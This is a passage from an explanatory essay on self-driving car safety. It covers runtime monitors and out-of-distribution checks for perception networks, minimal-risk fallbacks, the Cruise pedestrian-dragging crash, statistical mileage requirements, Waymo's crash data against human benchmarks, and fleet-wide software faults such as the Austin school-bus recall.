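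The original monitor often brakes unnecessarily because it has no information about which lane an obstacle is in. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle. With the original monitor and the obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in only one of ten runs. Their extension lets the monitor use the network's lane markings, so it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and eases off the throttle for those beside it. This raised the number of completed runs to seven of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in every run without a monitor and in none with either monitor.

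The extension can also send the obstacle's location to the driving software, so that the car can steer around it instead of stopping. In a separate simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues describe moving traffic as an open problem.

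Their extension lets the monitor use lane markings, which adds a less obvious weakness because lane detection and obstacle detection can fail together. Both start from the same sensor data, so glare could hide a pedestrian and a lane marking at the same time. In the experiment, one network also computed both. They argue that the extension is safe because neither function depends on the other's output, but this does not rule out a shared failure. If both functions fail, the risk of an unsafe action is f₁ under the original design and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under the extension. Here f₁ is the chance that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ is the same chance for the missed obstacle, and f₃ is the chance that the lane error misleads the monitor.

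With illustrative values of 10%, 90% and 50%, the risk rises from 10% to about 50%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which can be true only if the two functions rarely fail together. They did not measure how often both fail together.

### Recognizing unfamiliar input

Another approach is to detect conditions for which the network was not trained. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use SafeML in simulated groups of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven leader. SafeML measures how far the colors in a camera image differ from those in the training images, then estimates the probability that a difference that large would occur by chance. If this probability is 1% or less for any of the three color channels, the system stops relying on the network to read traffic signs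 and switches to simpler cruise control.

This test can usefully warn of fog or a failing camera, but passing it does not guarantee that the network's answer is right. A pedestrian in an unusual pose may appear in an image with ordinary colors, and the network may easily classify an image with odd ones. By design, the test also flags 1% to 3% of familiar images, which at 30 images a second would average about one false warning every one to three seconds. These warnings would usually come in bursts because consecutive images are alike. A practical system would have to wait for several warnings before acting, which would delay its response to a real change.

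### Stopping with the least risk

All these protections depend on the car having a safe response to a detected problem. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a second, simpler driving system that takes over if the main one has a critical error and brings the car to a "minimal risk condition". This backup needs working sensors and enough driving ability to reach the side of the road, because a car that just loses power and stops in a tunnel or the fast lane of a highway may be hit. It also depends on someone or something detecting the error, and Törngren and colleagues concede that the consequences of an undetected error are unknown.

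A minimal-risk maneuver can be a false action. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, as its designers had intended for such cases, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been safer, but the software no longer registered that she was under the car.

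### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death, by the same zero-failure formula that applies to software tests. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

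Testing only the perception system, on recorded images, would be no easier. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving a sufficiently low death rate on German roads would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled images. Labeling them would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of their assumptions are rough guesses, including the requirement that automated cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers.

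Today's fleet is far larger than Kalra and Paddock's. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its own comparison with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

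| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark excludes freeways and comes from police records of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

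Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The serious-injury row omits crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report in time, but even ten additional serious crashes would leave the reduction at 78%. Neither the correction nor the missing crashes could explain the whole difference.

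### Checks by others

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Because robotaxi companies must report even tiny scrapes, its researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

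The results differed widely between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes, so they do not contradict each other, but Waymo's alone gives a more favorable picture of how often its cars are in collisions there.

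Some critics object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses part of the objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles.

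These results provide little information about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human-driven ones.

Waymo has improved least on front-to-rear crashes. It had only 48% fewer of these, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and they now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The published totals do not separate the cases in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind, or show how many crashes followed unnecessary braking, so we cannot tell from them how much of the remaining harm comes from false actions.

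### Deaths are still too few to count

The data establish that Waymo vehicles on city streets have injury crashes much less often than human drivers do, and also have much lower rates of crashes causing serious injury or death, counted together. There is not enough data to determine the death rate separately.

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco struck a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Tucson news site's *Data* describes the second death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell and was run over by another car. Neither crash is evidence that Waymo's software caused a death, but a comparison that counts deaths regardless of fault has to include both.

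At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous, there would still be a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer. After two deaths, showing a lower rate than human drivers with 95% confidence would take about 580 million miles in total, provided no one else dies. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, so at that pace it would need roughly another year and a half. The national rate is an imperfect benchmark because it includes highways and rural roads.

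All these totals combine many versions of the software. Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs would restart the count after each update, leaving too few miles to learn much about serious crashes. That seems too strict for Waymo's injury rate, since the reduction was already 80% over the first 7.1 million miles. But a good record with earlier versions cannot rule out a rare new fault in the latest one.

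### One fault in every car

A software fault affects every car that runs the program, unlike a human driver's bad habit, which usually affects one car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars after the San Francisco collision. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. No driver would cover that distance in a lifetime, but a fleet as busy as Waymo's in spring 2026 would cover it every 18 days to six months.

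In the fall of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses stopped for children about 20 times. Waymo changed the software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The district continued to report violations after the update, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they do not appear in the crash comparison, even though this kind of missed action could kill a child.

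An advantage of shared software is that once engineers find a correction that works, they can install it in the whole fleet within days, while teaching the same lesson to thousands of human drivers takes much longer. The Austin case shows that the first correction may not be enough.

A fault outside the cars can disrupt a self-driving fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that the replies came late, and cars stood still in intersections until Waymo suspended its service. Each request was a sensible precaution, but the cars all relied on the same remote staff, and the designers had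 planned for only enough staff to handle ordinary days. Stopping is usually a safe state for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block ambulances and fire engines in an emergency.

A company can also stop its whole fleet from driving in certain conditions before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones, though *Data* found no reports of construction-zone incidents in Phoenix.

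### What carries over to other machines

The problem of correlated images applies to any machine that looks repeatedly at the same scene. A simple verified monitor can also protect a warehouse robot or a slow delivery vehicle if engineers can define the danger simply and the machine can stop.

The fleet evidence applies less well to reactor shutdown systems and weapons. Robotaxis meet pedestrians, cyclists and other cars all day, and police records allow comparison with human drivers. Reactor shutdown systems and missile interceptors face real demands far too rarely to build up a similar record. Weapons also face enemies who try to fool them, while pedestrians seldom try to fool a car.

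A safe stop is just as hard to transfer to other machines, because an aircraft in flight and an air-defense battery under attack have no equivalent to it. If a battery stopped firing whenever its input looked unfamiliar, an attacker could disable it by producing unfamiliar input.
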